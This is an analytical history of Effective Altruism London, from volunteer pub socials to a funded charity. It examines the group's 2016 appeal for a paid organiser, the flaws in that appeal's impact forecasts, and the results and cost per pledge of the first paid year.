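# Effective Altruism London: from volunteer meetup to funded organisation, 2012–2019

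## Origins and the volunteer years, 2012–2015

Effective Altruism London (EA London) was a local group for people who wanted to use evidence and reasoning to do more good. It started as pub evenings that one volunteer, Sam Hilton, organised alongside a day job. In 2016 it became a registered charity and Hilton became its full-time paid organiser. By 2019 a grant funded a full-time employee, and in 2022 the group took the name Effective Altruism UK. Most accounts of its early years come from Hilton, from David Nash, who later ran it, or from people in the same circle. They are often frank about what went wrong, but they are insiders, and some wrote years after the events.

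### The movement and its organisations

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. In practice, this often means giving to charities that achieve more per pound, or choosing a career for its effect on the world. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces the movement to at least four communities that grew together between 2008 and 2012, including a circle of Oxford philosophers, the American charity evaluator GiveWell and the readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum. Many early members had read the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in his 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the distant poor.

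Giving What We Can (GWWC) began in Oxford in 2009. Its members publicly take the GWWC pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. GWWC hired its first staff in summer 2012, and by that November it had more than 250 members and chapters on three continents.

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, followed in 2011. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) started the same year as an umbrella for the two, and its founders coined the phrase "effective altruism" while setting it up, according to CEA's *Our history*. CEA later became EA London's funder but never ran it, despite the similar name.

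### Hilton's route to London

Hilton posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the username weeatquince. According to a short biography in *Effective Altruism London* (weeatquince, 2016), a funding appeal posted there, Hilton started helping GWWC with research and outreach in Oxford in early 2011. In 2012 and 2013 Hilton helped run two small charities that spread effective altruist ideas, The Life You Can Save and THINK, and from 2013 worked as a policy adviser at the Treasury while running activities in London.

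The Life You Can Save developed within GWWC before becoming a separate organisation. The High Impact Network (THINK) launched in August 2012 with around 25 volunteers and a presence on about a dozen American campuses, according to the EA Forum's *THINK* entry. Anthis says it had dissipated within a couple of years as student groups became more independent. Hilton's later advice to organisers discusses at length why local groups fizzle out, perhaps partly because of what happened to THINK.

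Holly Morgan had a similar background to Hilton. In The Life You Can Save's *I just want everyone to be happy :-)*, Morgan says she set up GWWC's Oxford chapter, then managed all its chapters worldwide, and in the summer of 2012 took over the effort to turn The Life You Can Save into an organisation. In 2017 Hilton credited her with helping to found EA London four years earlier, but did not say how she had helped.

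Claire Nyquist is harder to trace. In a notice on the events website Meetup, the other hosts of a joint event described EA London as "an enterprising group run by Samuel Hilton and Claire Nyquist". The event featured Alan Fenwick, director of a charity that treats intestinal worms. The notice is undated, but its reading list includes a blog post from March 2013, so Nyquist was helping to run the group at some point after that. Nash began volunteering around 2014.

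### When the group began

Accounts of when the group started range from early 2012 to summer 2013. In the earliest account, *How I organise a growing effective altruism group in a big city* (weeatquince, 2015), Hilton recalled starting regular EA socials in London in the summer of 2013. In 2017 Hilton dated the first EA London social to April 2013. Nash (2019), in *Effective Altruism London Landscape*, wrote that Hilton had started the group in 2012. Volunteer editors of the EA Forum's wiki first wrote in its *Effective Altruism London* entry that the group formed "in early 2012". They later changed this to a launch by Hilton in March 2012, which remains the date in the wiki's *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)* entry.

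The two 2013 dates are compatible, since the first evening was in April and the socials had become fairly regular by the summer. Even so, "regular" overstates how often they took place. Hilton called them "infrequent" a few lines later in the same post, and at first they happened only every few months.

The March 2012 start date is harder to explain. The most likely explanation is that it counts the irregular GWWC events Hilton had "for a while" been helping with before the first pub evening. Treating those events as the start of the London group could date it to 2012 without contradicting Hilton. The names of the London group and GWWC were almost interchangeable. A month later, GWWC republished Hilton's post on its own blog as Giving What We Can's *How I organise a growing chapter in a big city* (2015), with the same pub evenings now called "Giving What We Can social events".

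People in the movement were also still arguing over what to call it in March 2012, so a London meeting that month would more naturally have gone under GWWC's name than under "EA London". Anthis lists "high impact philanthropy" and "rational altruism" among the rival names, and thinks "effective altruism" became the settled name only with a talk Singer gave in February 2013.

This explanation has two problems. Hilton never said where or when those irregular events took place, and some may not have been in London, because Hilton had been helping GWWC in Oxford since 2011. It also doesn't account for Nash's version, in which the 2012 project consisted mainly of monthly socials and occasional talks. Hilton remembered no monthly events until well after the summer of 2013. Nash joined later and must have learned the early history second-hand.

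Hilton's own statements from 2015, 2016 and 2017 all point to 2013, while the 2012 dates appear only in 2019 or later, with no named event. So 2013 is the better date for socials under the effective altruism name, though there was probably some earlier London activity under GWWC's name. Recollections like these are decent evidence for the order of events but poor evidence for the month. A dated notice for a London event in 2012 would settle the question.

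### Thirty minutes a month

By early 2015, Hilton had noticed with some surprise that the group was growing fast even though organising it took less than half an hour a month. The how-to post that followed was for people with jobs, in cities without a group, who wanted to run one that worked with as little organising as possible.

For the first event, the organiser picks a time and a pub, makes a Facebook event and invites any friends who might be interested. At least one friend has to be certain to come, so that the organiser has company if nobody else turns up. Hilton allowed about 20 minutes for this. The next event takes less time because the organiser can copy the old Facebook event and invite the same people again.

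Hilton strongly preferred to list the group on Meetup.com, which charges organisers a fee, with plenty of popular labels so that strangers could find it in searches. Hilton also ran a Facebook group rather than a page, because group members can add their own friends. Every London event appeared on both sites. The other publicity consisted of asking people to bring friends and writing to the organisers of neighbouring groups: humanists, philosophy clubs, LessWrong readers and religious societies.

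The London events were usually at seven on a weekday evening in a central pub, ideally a cheap one with some vegetarian food, space to book and no background music. Most had a theme, such as how to choose between causes, or lab-grown meat, where the guest was the director of a research charity in the field. Preparing a theme took the organiser almost no work, since a list of questions in the event description was enough.

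Hilton wrote those descriptions for people who had never come, or had come once, and included a phone number and a line saying they could turn up at any time. On the night, signs directed people to the table. The host talked to the newcomers and, about halfway through, stood up and suggested that everyone move around, because guests had complained of spending a whole evening with the same few people.

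Everything else was optional. Answering emails was the biggest drain after the events themselves, and Hilton advised organisers who were short of time to ignore them or send a standard reply. Hilton also advised organisers who were losing heart to hold fewer events and reuse the old description instead of giving up. Hilton followed this advice, and *Meetup : Super fun EA London Pub Social Meetup* (weeatquince, 2015), a notice first posted in February 2015, was still in use for a social in April 2016.

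Hilton allowed that the group's growth might have been due to chance rather than the method. London is enormous, the wider movement was growing, and the group had by then hosted at least one famous speaker. A reader who had just started a group in Frankfurt had spent five to ten hours on it, and thought that just posting an event did not work in a smaller city, where people needed a proper programme before they would come. A month later, the same reader reported that the second and third meetings had gone well and that keeping a group going took little effort after all. A how-to post like this is a good record of what one organiser did, but it cannot show that the same method would produce a similar group elsewhere, because organisers whose groups failed after following it had little reason to write about it.

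Another reader objected that the 30 minutes in the title was misleading, because most of the work of running a group goes into the meetings and the socialising around them. This reader thought the title was perhaps a way of getting attention for fairly obvious advice. Hilton conceded that the figure left out time spent at events, but did not think of the socials as work, would have gone to them anyway, and had sometimes asked other people to host. A third reader had understood the title to mean 30 minutes of overhead.

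The objector was right on the narrow question, but the figure of thirty minutes a month, or six hours a year, was also soon out of date. In early 2016, Hilton estimated that organising events, strategy, managing volunteers and administration had taken roughly 200 hours over the previous twelve months. The half-hour figure fits a group that only holds a pub night, and by the middle of 2015 EA London was trying to do much more.

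### The Singer talks

Hilton recommended that a group wanting to grow faster hold one big, well-publicised event, and gave the example of a Peter Singer talk to a crowd of 400, which had "helped the group take off". The dates seem to conflict, because Nash's review of 2015 places EA London's Singer talks in June of that year, four months after Hilton's post.

Singer had given an earlier talk at King's College London on 4 June 2014, followed by an on-stage interview with Anja Steinbauer of *Philosophy Now* magazine. PhilEvents' *Effective Altruism, A New Movement Emerges* (2014) lists "Effective Altruism" and GWWC's London chapter as the organisers. Hilton almost certainly meant this talk, though the figure of 400 rests on Hilton's word. The sentence about the crowd was probably not a later addition to Hilton's post. Hilton did promise to edit the post after the complaint about its title,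 but the version on GWWC's blog, dated 5 March 2015, has the same sentence.

Singer came back the following summer with a new book, *The Most Good You Can Do*. Conway Hall's *How to be an Effective Altruist* (2015) records that his first London talk, on 8 June 2015, sold out. The philosopher Nigel Warburton chaired it, and all profits went to the Against Malaria Foundation. Tickets cost £5 or £15. Singer lectured in Oxford on 9 June and gave his second London talk on 11 June.

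Hilton later reported that two large talks in 2015 sold 400 and 150 tickets and drew about 330 and 110 people. Hilton did not name the speaker, but the description fits the June talks. Nearly one in five ticket-holders missed the larger talk, so the round figure of 400 for 2014 may also overstate attendance if it was a count of tickets.

### The strategy review of summer 2015

In the spring of 2015 EA London held its first strategy meeting and divided its plans among project teams, each with a leader. *EA London Strategy Quarterly* (DavidNash, 2015) covers the twelve weeks from 25 April to 18 July and reports what each team had intended and what came of it, with a heading for what went wrong. It is better evidence than the recollections because Nash compared results with goals the teams had set beforehand, and did so within weeks.

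University outreach went best. The team messaged 13 students from the Facebook group, and 11 offered some kind of help, from telling friends to founding a society. Active members were setting up societies at four universities but had missed most of the deadlines for freshers' fairs, where student societies do much of their recruiting. A smaller project to reply to people who got in touch through Meetup also worked. All four people who wrote got a reply the same day, and three ended up volunteering. More people had joined GWWC's London mailing list, but nobody had replied to them.

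The workplace team never met because its leader did not have the time. Nash proposed monthly check-ins with team leaders so that someone else could take over a stalled project sooner. The career groups produced only a Facebook group for people in finance and one meeting for programmers. A casino night had been listed as a possible event, but Nash had heard nothing more about it.

The membership figures look impressive:

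| | 25 April 2015 | 18 July 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetup members | 271 | 423 | +56% |
| Active Meetup members | 102 | 116 | +14% |
| Facebook group members | 239 | 351 | +47% |

In the twelve weeks covered by the middle row, the Meetup group gained 152 members but only 14 active ones. The Singer talks took place in this period, and The Lecture List's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) sent ticket buyers for the Conway Hall talk to EA London's Meetup page. A fair number of the new members may have joined to get a seat at a talk and never come to a pub meetup. Nash reported more people attending events each month but gave no attendance figures.

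Nash said that the job of organising the monthly socials still tended to fall to the same person, although the goal had been to get more people organising them. The socials were also mostly held in pubs after work, which might put off anyone who did not fancy "a dingy pub on a weeknight in Holborn". Hilton's format had been easy to run because it needed only one person and a pub, but relying on both was now limiting a group with several hundred names on its lists.

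Nobody yet knew what the group was achieving. In February a reader of Hilton's post asked whether anyone had taken the GWWC pledge who would not have done so without EA London. In July the group took on a new project to measure whether people were giving more, giving more effectively or changing careers because of EA London.

The same review contains the first mention of funding. Members had approached EA Ventures, which CEA was trying out that year as a kind of venture-capital fund for effective altruist projects. Its staff wanted a more specific plan before funding anything. They did not want to pay for a marketing campaign for now, but were potentially interested in funding a coordinator for all of London. CEA closed EA Ventures in 2016, and by February of that year Hilton was asking members of the movement to pay for the post.

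## The 2016 appeal for a paid organiser

On 5 February 2016 Hilton, posting as weeatquince, asked readers of the EA Forum to pay for a coordinator for London. When the organisers drafted the request that January, EA London had 682 members on Meetup, 634 on Facebook and 299 email addresses, which they reckoned to be about 1,000 different people. The Meetup group had gained 500 members in a year, and EA London was holding about six events a month, up from two. The organisers estimated that 600 people had attended an event in the past year and that 75 came regularly. Most of the events were still socials, and Hilton had put in 200 hours over the year, or about four a week.

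### The terms

Hilton would work 32 or 40 hours a week at £10 an hour, depending on how much money came in. At 40 hours a week, a year's pay would be about £20,800, near the bottom of the £20,000 to £30,000 that the organisers budgeted for staff. They wanted another £1,000 to £5,000 for marketing and events. The project would go ahead only if they had £25,000 by 20 March.

Kit Harris, a donor known to many of the appeal's readers, offered to match other donations until the total reached £30,000. The rest of the movement had to give at least £12,500, and ideally £15,000. Harris made his donation depend on theirs because he wanted the project to happen only if the community thought it highly valuable. The appeal was not a very independent test of the community's opinion, because the organisers mainly hoped for donations from Londoners who knew the group first-hand, and they warned that these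 people were probably biased in its favour. EA London was not yet a registered charity, so it could mostly collect only promises to donate later. The organisers estimated a 65% chance of getting enough.

The timing of the appeal depended on Hilton's career. Hilton was working part-time at the Treasury and wanted a change, but many of the likely jobs were full-time and would leave no more than an hour or two a week for EA London. Unless other volunteers stepped in, the group's activities would shrink to perhaps one social a month. Donors were therefore deciding whether Hilton would work for the group full-time or hardly at all, and the organisers counted as benefits only what the paid post would add to this reduced level of activity.

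A small volunteer board would advise Hilton and step in if the work went badly. The organisers did not yet know who would sit on it.

### The case for paying

The organisers argued that volunteers could no longer meet demand. Two large talks and a careers workshop had sold out, they had turned people away, and they were declining invitations to speak. Their best example was the workshop, which 80,000 Hours ran. Nine people changed their career plans and four took the GWWC pledge, which the appeal's opening lines gave as 19% of attendees.

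The 19% figure represents only four of the 21 people who attended, although 79 had signed up. Nearly three-quarters of the places at the sold-out event went unused, and overbooking would have been a cheaper fix than paying a salary.

London itself was a better argument for a paid organiser. It had nine million people, a lot of money and the national government. Several organisations close to the movement were based there, including the Against Malaria Foundation and Founders Pledge, which asks start-up founders to promise part of their proceeds to charity. An organiser there could follow up any publicity by meeting people in person, and there would be no shortage of people to meet. The organisers believed London already had the largest non-student effective altruism community of any city.

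The organisers valued the post mainly as an experiment, since they knew of no other city with a paid coordinator. Hilton would try different kinds of advertising, workshops, giving circles and Meetup groups with names such as "Christians for doing good", record how quickly people from each route took to the ideas, and publish the results for other cities to copy. Growth was the last of three aims, after learning how to build a community and supporting the people already in it. At a recent strategy meeting, supporters had rejected a plan to reach as many people as possible. The organisers also feared that a movement growing too fast would lose some of its key ideas and attract people for the wrong reasons.

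Their forecasts do not fit these priorities very well. For the coming year they predicted 1,500 to 2,500 new contacts, 400 to 800 new attendees, 50 to 250 new regulars, 20 to 55 GWWC pledges and 10 to 30 significant career changes. These all measure growth or changed behaviour. They set no target for what they should learn from the experiment, so a year that missed the forecasts but taught them something useful would have looked like any other failed year.

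### The organisers' case against themselves

The organisers also listed the best reasons not to give. They said they were likely to be biased, and that Hilton's first estimate of the group's impact had been much higher than later ones. They also said they might want the money or the status, that most social programmes fail, and that the evidence that this one would succeed was weak. They acknowledged that their estimates might be "poorly constructed speculative nonsense". Elsewhere in the appeal, they mentioned reports that humanist and secular organisations had found paid city organisers a poor use of money, which was the closest the appeal came to evidence about the job itself.

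They responded to the charge of bias by pointing out that Hilton and another member had predicted the results of the group's survey before collecting them, and had guessed too low. That is mildly reassuring, but it only tests whether the two could predict people's answers. It was harder to tell whether those answers matched anything people had done.

Another objection was that a movement that spends its money on its own growth helps nobody. Hurford (2015) had made a fuller version of this objection a few months earlier in *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, arguing that each step between a donation and the people it should eventually help is another point where the plan can fail. Hurford's example was paying someone to find mentors for student groups, whose members would one day earn money and give it away. EA London's plan had only slightly fewer steps. Donors would pay Hilton to run events,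 someone at an event would have to pledge, and that person would have to keep the pledge for years. Hurford still thought such projects worth funding, and aimed to split donations evenly between them and charities that help people directly.

### Why CEA's outreach team declined

The organisers had first asked Effective Altruism Outreach (EAO), the team within CEA that worked on growing the movement, to fund the post. EAO declined, although EA Ventures had shown interest in 2015.

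The organisers included in the appeal Kerry Vaughan's explanation of why EAO was not funding the post itself. EAO would want anyone it paid for this work to belong to its own team, but it was short of managers and had not yet worked out what a local organiser should do. Vaughan also wanted "very high credence in the person" before hiring anyone else, and did not have it yet. EAO still called it "totally reasonable" for members of the movement to fund the post themselves, and had its own plans for city coordinators later.

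Most of EAO's reasons for refusing concerned its own capacity, so it could consistently approve of others paying. But the project depended entirely on one person, and a donor would have been wise to give the remark about Hilton more weight than the general goodwill. Other people who knew Hilton disagreed with that remark. The first person to comment on the appeal could not say whether the project was worth funding, but found it hard to imagine anyone more capable of doing it.

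### Six regulars out of 21

The organisers estimated that EA London had significantly changed the behaviour of "25+" people in the past year. The figure came mostly from a survey at its socials, which asked whether the events had affected any of the respondent's behaviours, on a scale from 1 (no effect) to 4 (a big effect). Of 21 regular attendees, two answered 3 and four answered 4. The organisers counted all six (29%) as significant changes.

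They then multiplied their estimate of the number of regulars by that share and got 21.1 people. They rounded this up to 25 to allow for the nine who had changed their career plans at the workshop, and wrote it as "25+" to account for people who had come only once or twice, whom they had barely measured.

The estimate depends on only six people, so if one of them had ticked 2 instead of 3, it would have dropped by three to four people. Even if the sample of regulars had been random, the 95% confidence interval would have been about 14% to 50%, or roughly 10 to 37 people out of 75. The sample was not random, because the respondents liked the group enough to keep coming and were answering its organisers at one of its own events.

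The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample size. "Any behaviours" could cover taking the GWWC pledge or just reading more about charities. The question also set no time limit, so a regular who had changed their behaviour in 2013 would count towards 2015. The other headline figure is weaker still, since it records only that 79% of the audience at a talk said they would think more about where they donated.

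80,000 Hours had the same difficulty with its own users. In its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), staff judged that they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it, because the people reporting it were supporters and about a quarter of them knew the staff personally. The share of people who knew the organiser was presumably higher at London's pub meetups.

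Several organisations may also have counted some of the same results. In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Shah (2016) described how, when a person passes through several groups on the way to a pledge, each group can count that pledge in full. The four pledges made at the workshop fit this pattern, since EA London hosted it, 80,000 Hours ran it and GWWC gained the members.

### Where the forecast came from

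The organisers made their forecast in two ways. First, several people who had worked on EA London estimated how many significant behaviour changes a paid year would add, and their combined answers gave a range of 80 to 135. Second, the organisers set aside London's record and estimated what £30,000 would achieve based on results at the two most similar organisations. GWWC had gained a pledge for about every £500 it spent, and 80,000 Hours a career change for every £1,667. From a weighted average of the two, the organisers expected about 45 changes (30 pledges and 15 career changes).

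These figures do not add up. Thirty pledges at £500 each and 15 career changes at £1,667 each cost about £40,000, which is £10,000 over the £30,000 budget. Two pledges and one career change cost £2,667 together, so £30,000 buys just over 11 such sets, or about 34 pledges and career changes in total.

| At £500 per pledge and £1,667 per career change | Pledges | Career changes | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
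| The organisers' forecast | 30 | 15 | 45 | £40,000 |
| Two pledges for each career change | 22–23 | 11 | 34 | £30,000 |
| Two-thirds of the money spent on pledges | 40 | 6 | 46 | £30,000 |

Judging by the bottom row, the organisers may have weighted the money two to one in favour of pledges, got a total of about 45, and then mistakenly split that total two to one as well. This is a guess, but it gives a figure very close to theirs.

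They widened their mistaken estimates of 30 pledges and 15 career changes into ranges of 20 to 40 and 10 to 20. They thought comparisons of this kind were much more reliable than estimates from experience, but still raised the upper limits to 55 and 30 because the first method had given higher numbers. These changes made the slip matter more, since the corrected figures, 22 or 23 pledges and 11 career changes, are almost at the bottom of the published ranges.

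80,000 Hours' *Our impact* calculated the £1,667 by dividing everything the charity had spent up to April 2015, about £313,000, by 188 "significant plan changes". A plan change meant that someone told 80,000 Hours it had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would do more good, even if they had not changed jobs. Under the charity's 2014 definition, someone who went from 55% to 75% likely to choose medical school could count. The figure also left out labour, which came to nearly five weeks of work per change. And 85 of the 188 changes came from online articles, which can reach thousands of readers at little extra cost, whereas a London organiser can meet only a roomful of people at a time.

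The organisers also expected to raise more than £120,000 for top charities over the year. They took GWWC's estimate that each dollar given to it between 2009 and 2013 had led to $6 for such charities, and applied it to the two-thirds of their own impact that they expected to come from pledges. Split among 30 new pledgers, £120,000 is £4,000 each, or a tenth of a £40,000 income. To give that much within the year, all 30 would have had to earn £40,000 and pledge at the start of the year.

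### Hutchinson's correction

The first version of the appeal put GWWC's cost at £1,000 per new member. The day after it went up, Michelle Hutchinson, GWWC's executive director, commented that the 2015 figure was £260. GWWC had recently spent 100 hours writing to people who had already shown interest, and nine of them had joined. Assuming an hour cost £10, that was about £110 per new member.

Hilton had worked from an old GWWC prospectus and had perhaps confused pounds with dollars. Hutchinson replied that more recent data on members' lifetime giving implied about £460. Hilton then revised the calculation to use "just over £500", which was still about twice Hutchinson's first figure.

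Hilton saw that the correction raised the forecast for EA London but also made GWWC a stronger rival for the same money. The forecast rose even though nothing in London had changed, because the comparison method assumed that a London organiser would do as well per pound as GWWC and 80,000 Hours. At £260 per pledge, the two-to-one mix comes to 41 changes instead of 34, but the same £30,000 at GWWC would pay for about 115 new members. Because the method assumed equal cost-effectiveness, it could not give donors a reason to choose EA London over the other two organisations.

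Hutchinson's low figure also has a weakness. Hutchinson (2016), *Giving What We Can's 6 monthly update*, published three days later, gives a cost of £270 per new member over the latest half-year, which GWWC calculated by dividing its budget by the number of new members. Another commenter on the appeal objected that this does not show that the spending caused anyone to join. It also does not show what the next £30,000 would achieve. Shah later argued that organisations like GWWC probably fund their best activities first, so an extra pound is likely to do less than the average one. That made the gap between GWWC and EA London smaller than it looked, by an unknown amount.

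Donors funded the project, and Hilton began full-time work in June 2016. The forecasts for pledges and career changes proved too high. In *Lessons from a full-time community builder*, Hilton (2017) blamed this mainly on relying on what people said about their own behaviour.

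## The first paid year and its measured results, 2016–17

Hilton's account of the paid year, *Lessons from a full-time community builder*, covers 3 June 2016 to 7 June 2017. Hilton was assessing a job that only Hilton had done, so the unflattering findings are more credible than the flattering ones.

The work followed a three-stage model. People would hear of EA London, some would come to events, and some of those would start giving or working differently. Hilton measured awareness by the numbers on Meetup, Facebook and the mailing list, engagement mainly by attendance, and behaviour change by surveys and new projects. When a reader asked what evidence supported the model, Hilton replied that it was an ordinary marketing funnel with "buy our junk" replaced by "behaviour change". Hilton had no specific evidence that communities work this way, but had read nothing to suggest that they don't.

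Events took 22% of the working time, and raising awareness through the newsletter, the website, advertising and talks to other groups took another 22%. One such talk, listed on Meetup for January 2017, was about how future trends might change the way people do good. Sub-groups took 16% and strategy 12%. Measuring impact, running the charity and working with other organisations took 7% each. Experiments and campaigns took 6%, and one-to-one support, Facebook groups and interns together took 1%. Hilton wrote in a summary that 80% of the time went into events and publicity, which is correct only if that figure includes nearly all the time spent on strategy, measuring impact and running the charity.

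The 6% is low for a post that the organisers had presented to donors mainly as an experiment. Hilton acknowledged that structured experiments had probably received less time than planned.

Some of the paperwork was for registering the group as a charity, which the Charity Commission's register entry, *Effective Altruism UK*, dates to 7 December 2016, six months into the paid year. It became a charitable incorporated organisation, a form that lets a charity employ people and sign contracts in its own name. In its plan for 2018, Effective Altruism London (2017) counted this ability to pay organisers among its advantages. The charity's formal purposes are to promote civic responsibility, educate people about charitable giving and make charities more effective. They do not mention effective altruism.

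### What the year produced

EA London held about 70 events, which drew 900 different people, 240 of them more than once. The group also gained 3,000 new contacts. Monthly attendance rose from about 90 in the first few months to about 145 in the last few, and the regular monthly social doubled from 25 people to 50. The group supported seven new sub-groups: student societies at the London School of Economics (LSE) and University College London (UCL), two groups for people in policy, and one each for finance, animal welfare and Quakers.

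Far fewer people changed what they did. Hilton counted 18 large behaviour changes, 12 of them GWWC pledges and the other six of similar size. Another 174 people made smaller but significant changes to their beliefs or behaviour, including ten who took Try Giving, GWWC's temporary version of the pledge. Attendance grew over the year, but Hilton found no sign that behaviour changes were becoming more frequent. The data were noisy and incomplete, so Hilton could have missed a modest rise.

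Hilton then estimated that, without a paid organiser, volunteers would have produced a third of the attendance and behaviour change, a quarter of the new contacts, and the finance group. Hilton based this on the number and size of the events volunteers had run in earlier years. Subtracting a third of the behaviour change leaves 12 large changes, eight of them pledges, as the counterfactual impact of the funding.

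A third looks about right as the share of attendance that volunteers would have achieved without a paid organiser. The 2016 appeal had warned that without funding the group might shrink to one social a month, and the monthly social made up 28% of attendance at the start of the year and 34% at the end. It is less clear that a third is right for pledges, because someone willing to give away a tenth of their income might well have found a monthly pub social, or GWWC's website, without a paid organiser's help. If so, volunteers would have achieved more than a third of the pledges.

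### Forecasts and results

The forecasts in the 2016 appeal were also for the difference funding would make, so the middle column is the right comparison.

| | Forecast | Counterfactual result | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contacts | 1,500–2,500 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Different attendees | 400–800 | 600 | 900 |
| People at more than one event | 50–250 | 160 | 240 |
| GWWC pledges | 20–55 | 8 | 12 |
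| All large changes | 30–85 | 12 | 18 |

The attendance forecasts look very good partly because their ranges were wide and Hilton judged two of them by easier measures. Hilton compared the forecast of *new* regulars with everyone who came at least twice, and the forecast of *new* attendees with all attendees. The forecast of new attendees still holds when only newcomers are counted. The group recorded 769 of them between August 2016 and July 2017, and two-thirds of that, about 510, is within the forecast range.

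Behaviour changes fell well below even the lowest forecasts, assuming volunteers would have achieved nothing. There were 12 pledges against a lowest prediction of 20, and 18 large changes against a lowest prediction of 30.

Hilton mainly blamed the forecasts' reliance on self-reports. Some people had written on surveys that EA London's events had already drastically changed their behaviour, scoring the effect eight out of eight, but could not give clear evidence of any such change when the organisers questioned them. This casts further doubt on the "25+" changes claimed for 2015, which came mostly from a similar survey.

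Hilton also used a stricter definition in 2017, counting a new career plan as a large change only if, in Hilton's view, the person could show that they had already acted on it. The career forecast had drawn on results from 80,000 Hours, which counted changed intentions, so part of the shortfall comes from the stricter definition. Hilton thought, on anecdotal evidence, that regulars who said they meant to change often did so later.

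Neither point explains the difference between forecast and actual pledges very well. A GWWC pledge is a public act, and it counted the same way in both figures. The pledge forecast relied more on GWWC's costs than on surveys, and the likelier mistake was to assume that an organiser in one city would recruit pledgers as cheaply as GWWC did.

### The cost of a large change

EA London spent £19,510 over the year, of which £17,860 was pay. Dividing the total by the 12 counterfactual changes gives about £1,630 each.

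Hilton had also taken a low wage, and estimated the lost salary at £15,000. Hilton added this to the costs, assuming that all of it would otherwise have gone to charity. With some gifts in kind, such as books from CEA, the total comes to £34,800, or £2,900 per large change. Neither figure includes volunteers' time, which Hilton could not find a sensible way to value.

Both figures also depend on the estimate that volunteers would have achieved a third of the results. The direct cost per change rises to about £2,170 if they would have achieved half, and falls to £1,080 if they would have achieved none.

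Hilton's headline figure was $2,000 per pledge or equivalent, close to the direct cost at the exchange rate of the time. Hilton compared this with roughly $1,000 at other organisations that worked on growing the movement, and concluded that EA London was "somewhat less effective". Taken at face value, the figures imply that it was half as effective. The $1,000 was itself uncertain, and came from Hilton's conversations with people at those organisations.

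Published accounts suggest that it was not too low. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017* (2016) reports 945 new GWWC pledges in a year and total spending of £1,332,298 for 2016. That comes to £1,410 per pledge, even counting everything CEA spent on conferences, research and other work. The same crude calculation for EA London, which had 12 pledges, gives £1,630. 80,000 Hours put its marginal cost at under £250 per plan change, or about £500 including the value of staff time. This comparison is loose because plan changes are a weighted count and each may be smaller than a pledge.

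A commenter called Rob was more favourable to EA London than Hilton had been. Rob argued that a group half as cost-effective as CEA was still worth funding if CEA was not short of money. He also argued that, at $2,000 per pledge, supporting EA London was better than giving the money straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, because a new pledger would need to keep giving for only an extra year or so to make up the cost.

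Even at the higher cost of £2,900, someone earning £29,000 and giving a tenth of it would cover the cost in a year, provided they would otherwise have given nothing. But CEA estimated from members' own reports that only 36% of what GWWC members gave in 2015 would not have been given without its work. At that rate, the same pledger would take nearly three years to cover the cost.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* recommends crediting $10,000 to the work of recruiting each new 10% pledger. This would give an even more favourable estimate, valuing EA London's eight counterfactual pledges at $80,000, about three times its direct spending, if people who pledged in London were typical of those who pledge elsewhere.

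Rob's main criticism was that the assessment should have paid more attention to what the people involved could have been doing instead. Hilton replied that they had given up little. Hilton would most likely have stayed in government and doubted that this would have had much impact. The year out had done no harm, since Hilton was able to return to the civil service on a promotion. Nash was moving towards the kind of work he wanted, and other people had given little time.

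The reply is convincing about the work but does not address the money. If Hilton would have donated the missing £15,000, charity lost a substantial sum, which made up over 40% of the higher cost estimate. The reply also applies only to people in Hilton's position. One of Hilton's reasons against funding a second year was that Morgan, who might take over part of the job, could perhaps do more good elsewhere.

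### Which events brought people back

Hilton also compared how often newcomers at each type of event came to another event within 50 days. The figures cover August 2016 to July 2017.

| Type of event | Events | Newcomers | Returned within 50 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 23 | 263 | 48 | 18% |
| Workshop | 14 | 156 | 19 | 12% |
| Career networking | 10 | 106 | 8 | 8% |
| Talk | 16 | 221 | 15 | 7% |
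| Other | 11 | 23 | 11 | 48% |

Newcomers at socials were more than twice as likely to return as newcomers at talks, and the numbers are large enough that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap alone does not show that EA London should have replaced its talks with socials.

But socials and talks attract different people. Someone who spends an evening in a pub with strangers is probably looking for company and may already have decided to try the group, while someone at a talk may only care about the speaker or the subject. So the same person might have been just as likely to come back whichever event they went to first. Socials were also the most frequent events, so a newcomer who enjoyed one could always find another within 50 days, whereas someone who liked a talk on animal welfare might have had to wait months for anything similar. The "other" events had by far the highest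 return rate, but they drew only 23 newcomers, so these were probably people who already had some connection to the group.

Some attendance records were also missing. Hilton warned that the true number of returners was probably higher, and the table would mislead if the organisers had kept better records at some types of event than at others. They could have run a fairer test by randomly inviting half the new people on the mailing list to a social and half to a talk, then checking who was still coming a few months later. Even that would measure only who came back, since Hilton could not say which events had led to which pledges.

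### Sub-groups and projects

Hilton thought the totals missed some of the best results. Student groups were the clearest example, because the figures excluded their events and three pledges that EA London knew about. The founders of the LSE and UCL societies both started them because of their involvement in EA London. The group also helped societies at three other universities, added about 2,000 addresses to student mailing lists and arranged careers workshops for more than 250 students. Adding the three pledges to the year's 12 would raise the total by a quarter, but still leave it below the forecast range.

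Hilton also had high hopes for the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a network founded that year to help civil servants do more good through their careers. Volunteers in the civil service ran it alongside their jobs until August 2019, when a fund that supports projects in the movement gave it $40,000 towards a full-time post. According to EA Funds' *July 2019* (2019), the fund's managers made the grant largely on the promise of the idea and the reputation of its two founders, who were by then mostly busy with other projects. They hoped the new employee would measure HIPE's impact, so two years on there was still little evidence of how much good it did. The network was still running in 2023, when EA Forum's *Impactful Government Careers*, an entry under its later name, described it as offering workshops, research and career coaching.

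EA London has a weaker claim to credit for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a group of MPs and peers concerned with how policy affects people not yet born. Hilton wrote only that a past attendee had used contacts from EA London events to help set it up. The attendee was probably Tildy Stokes, since Hilton elsewhere thanked a "Tildy" for work on policy in London.

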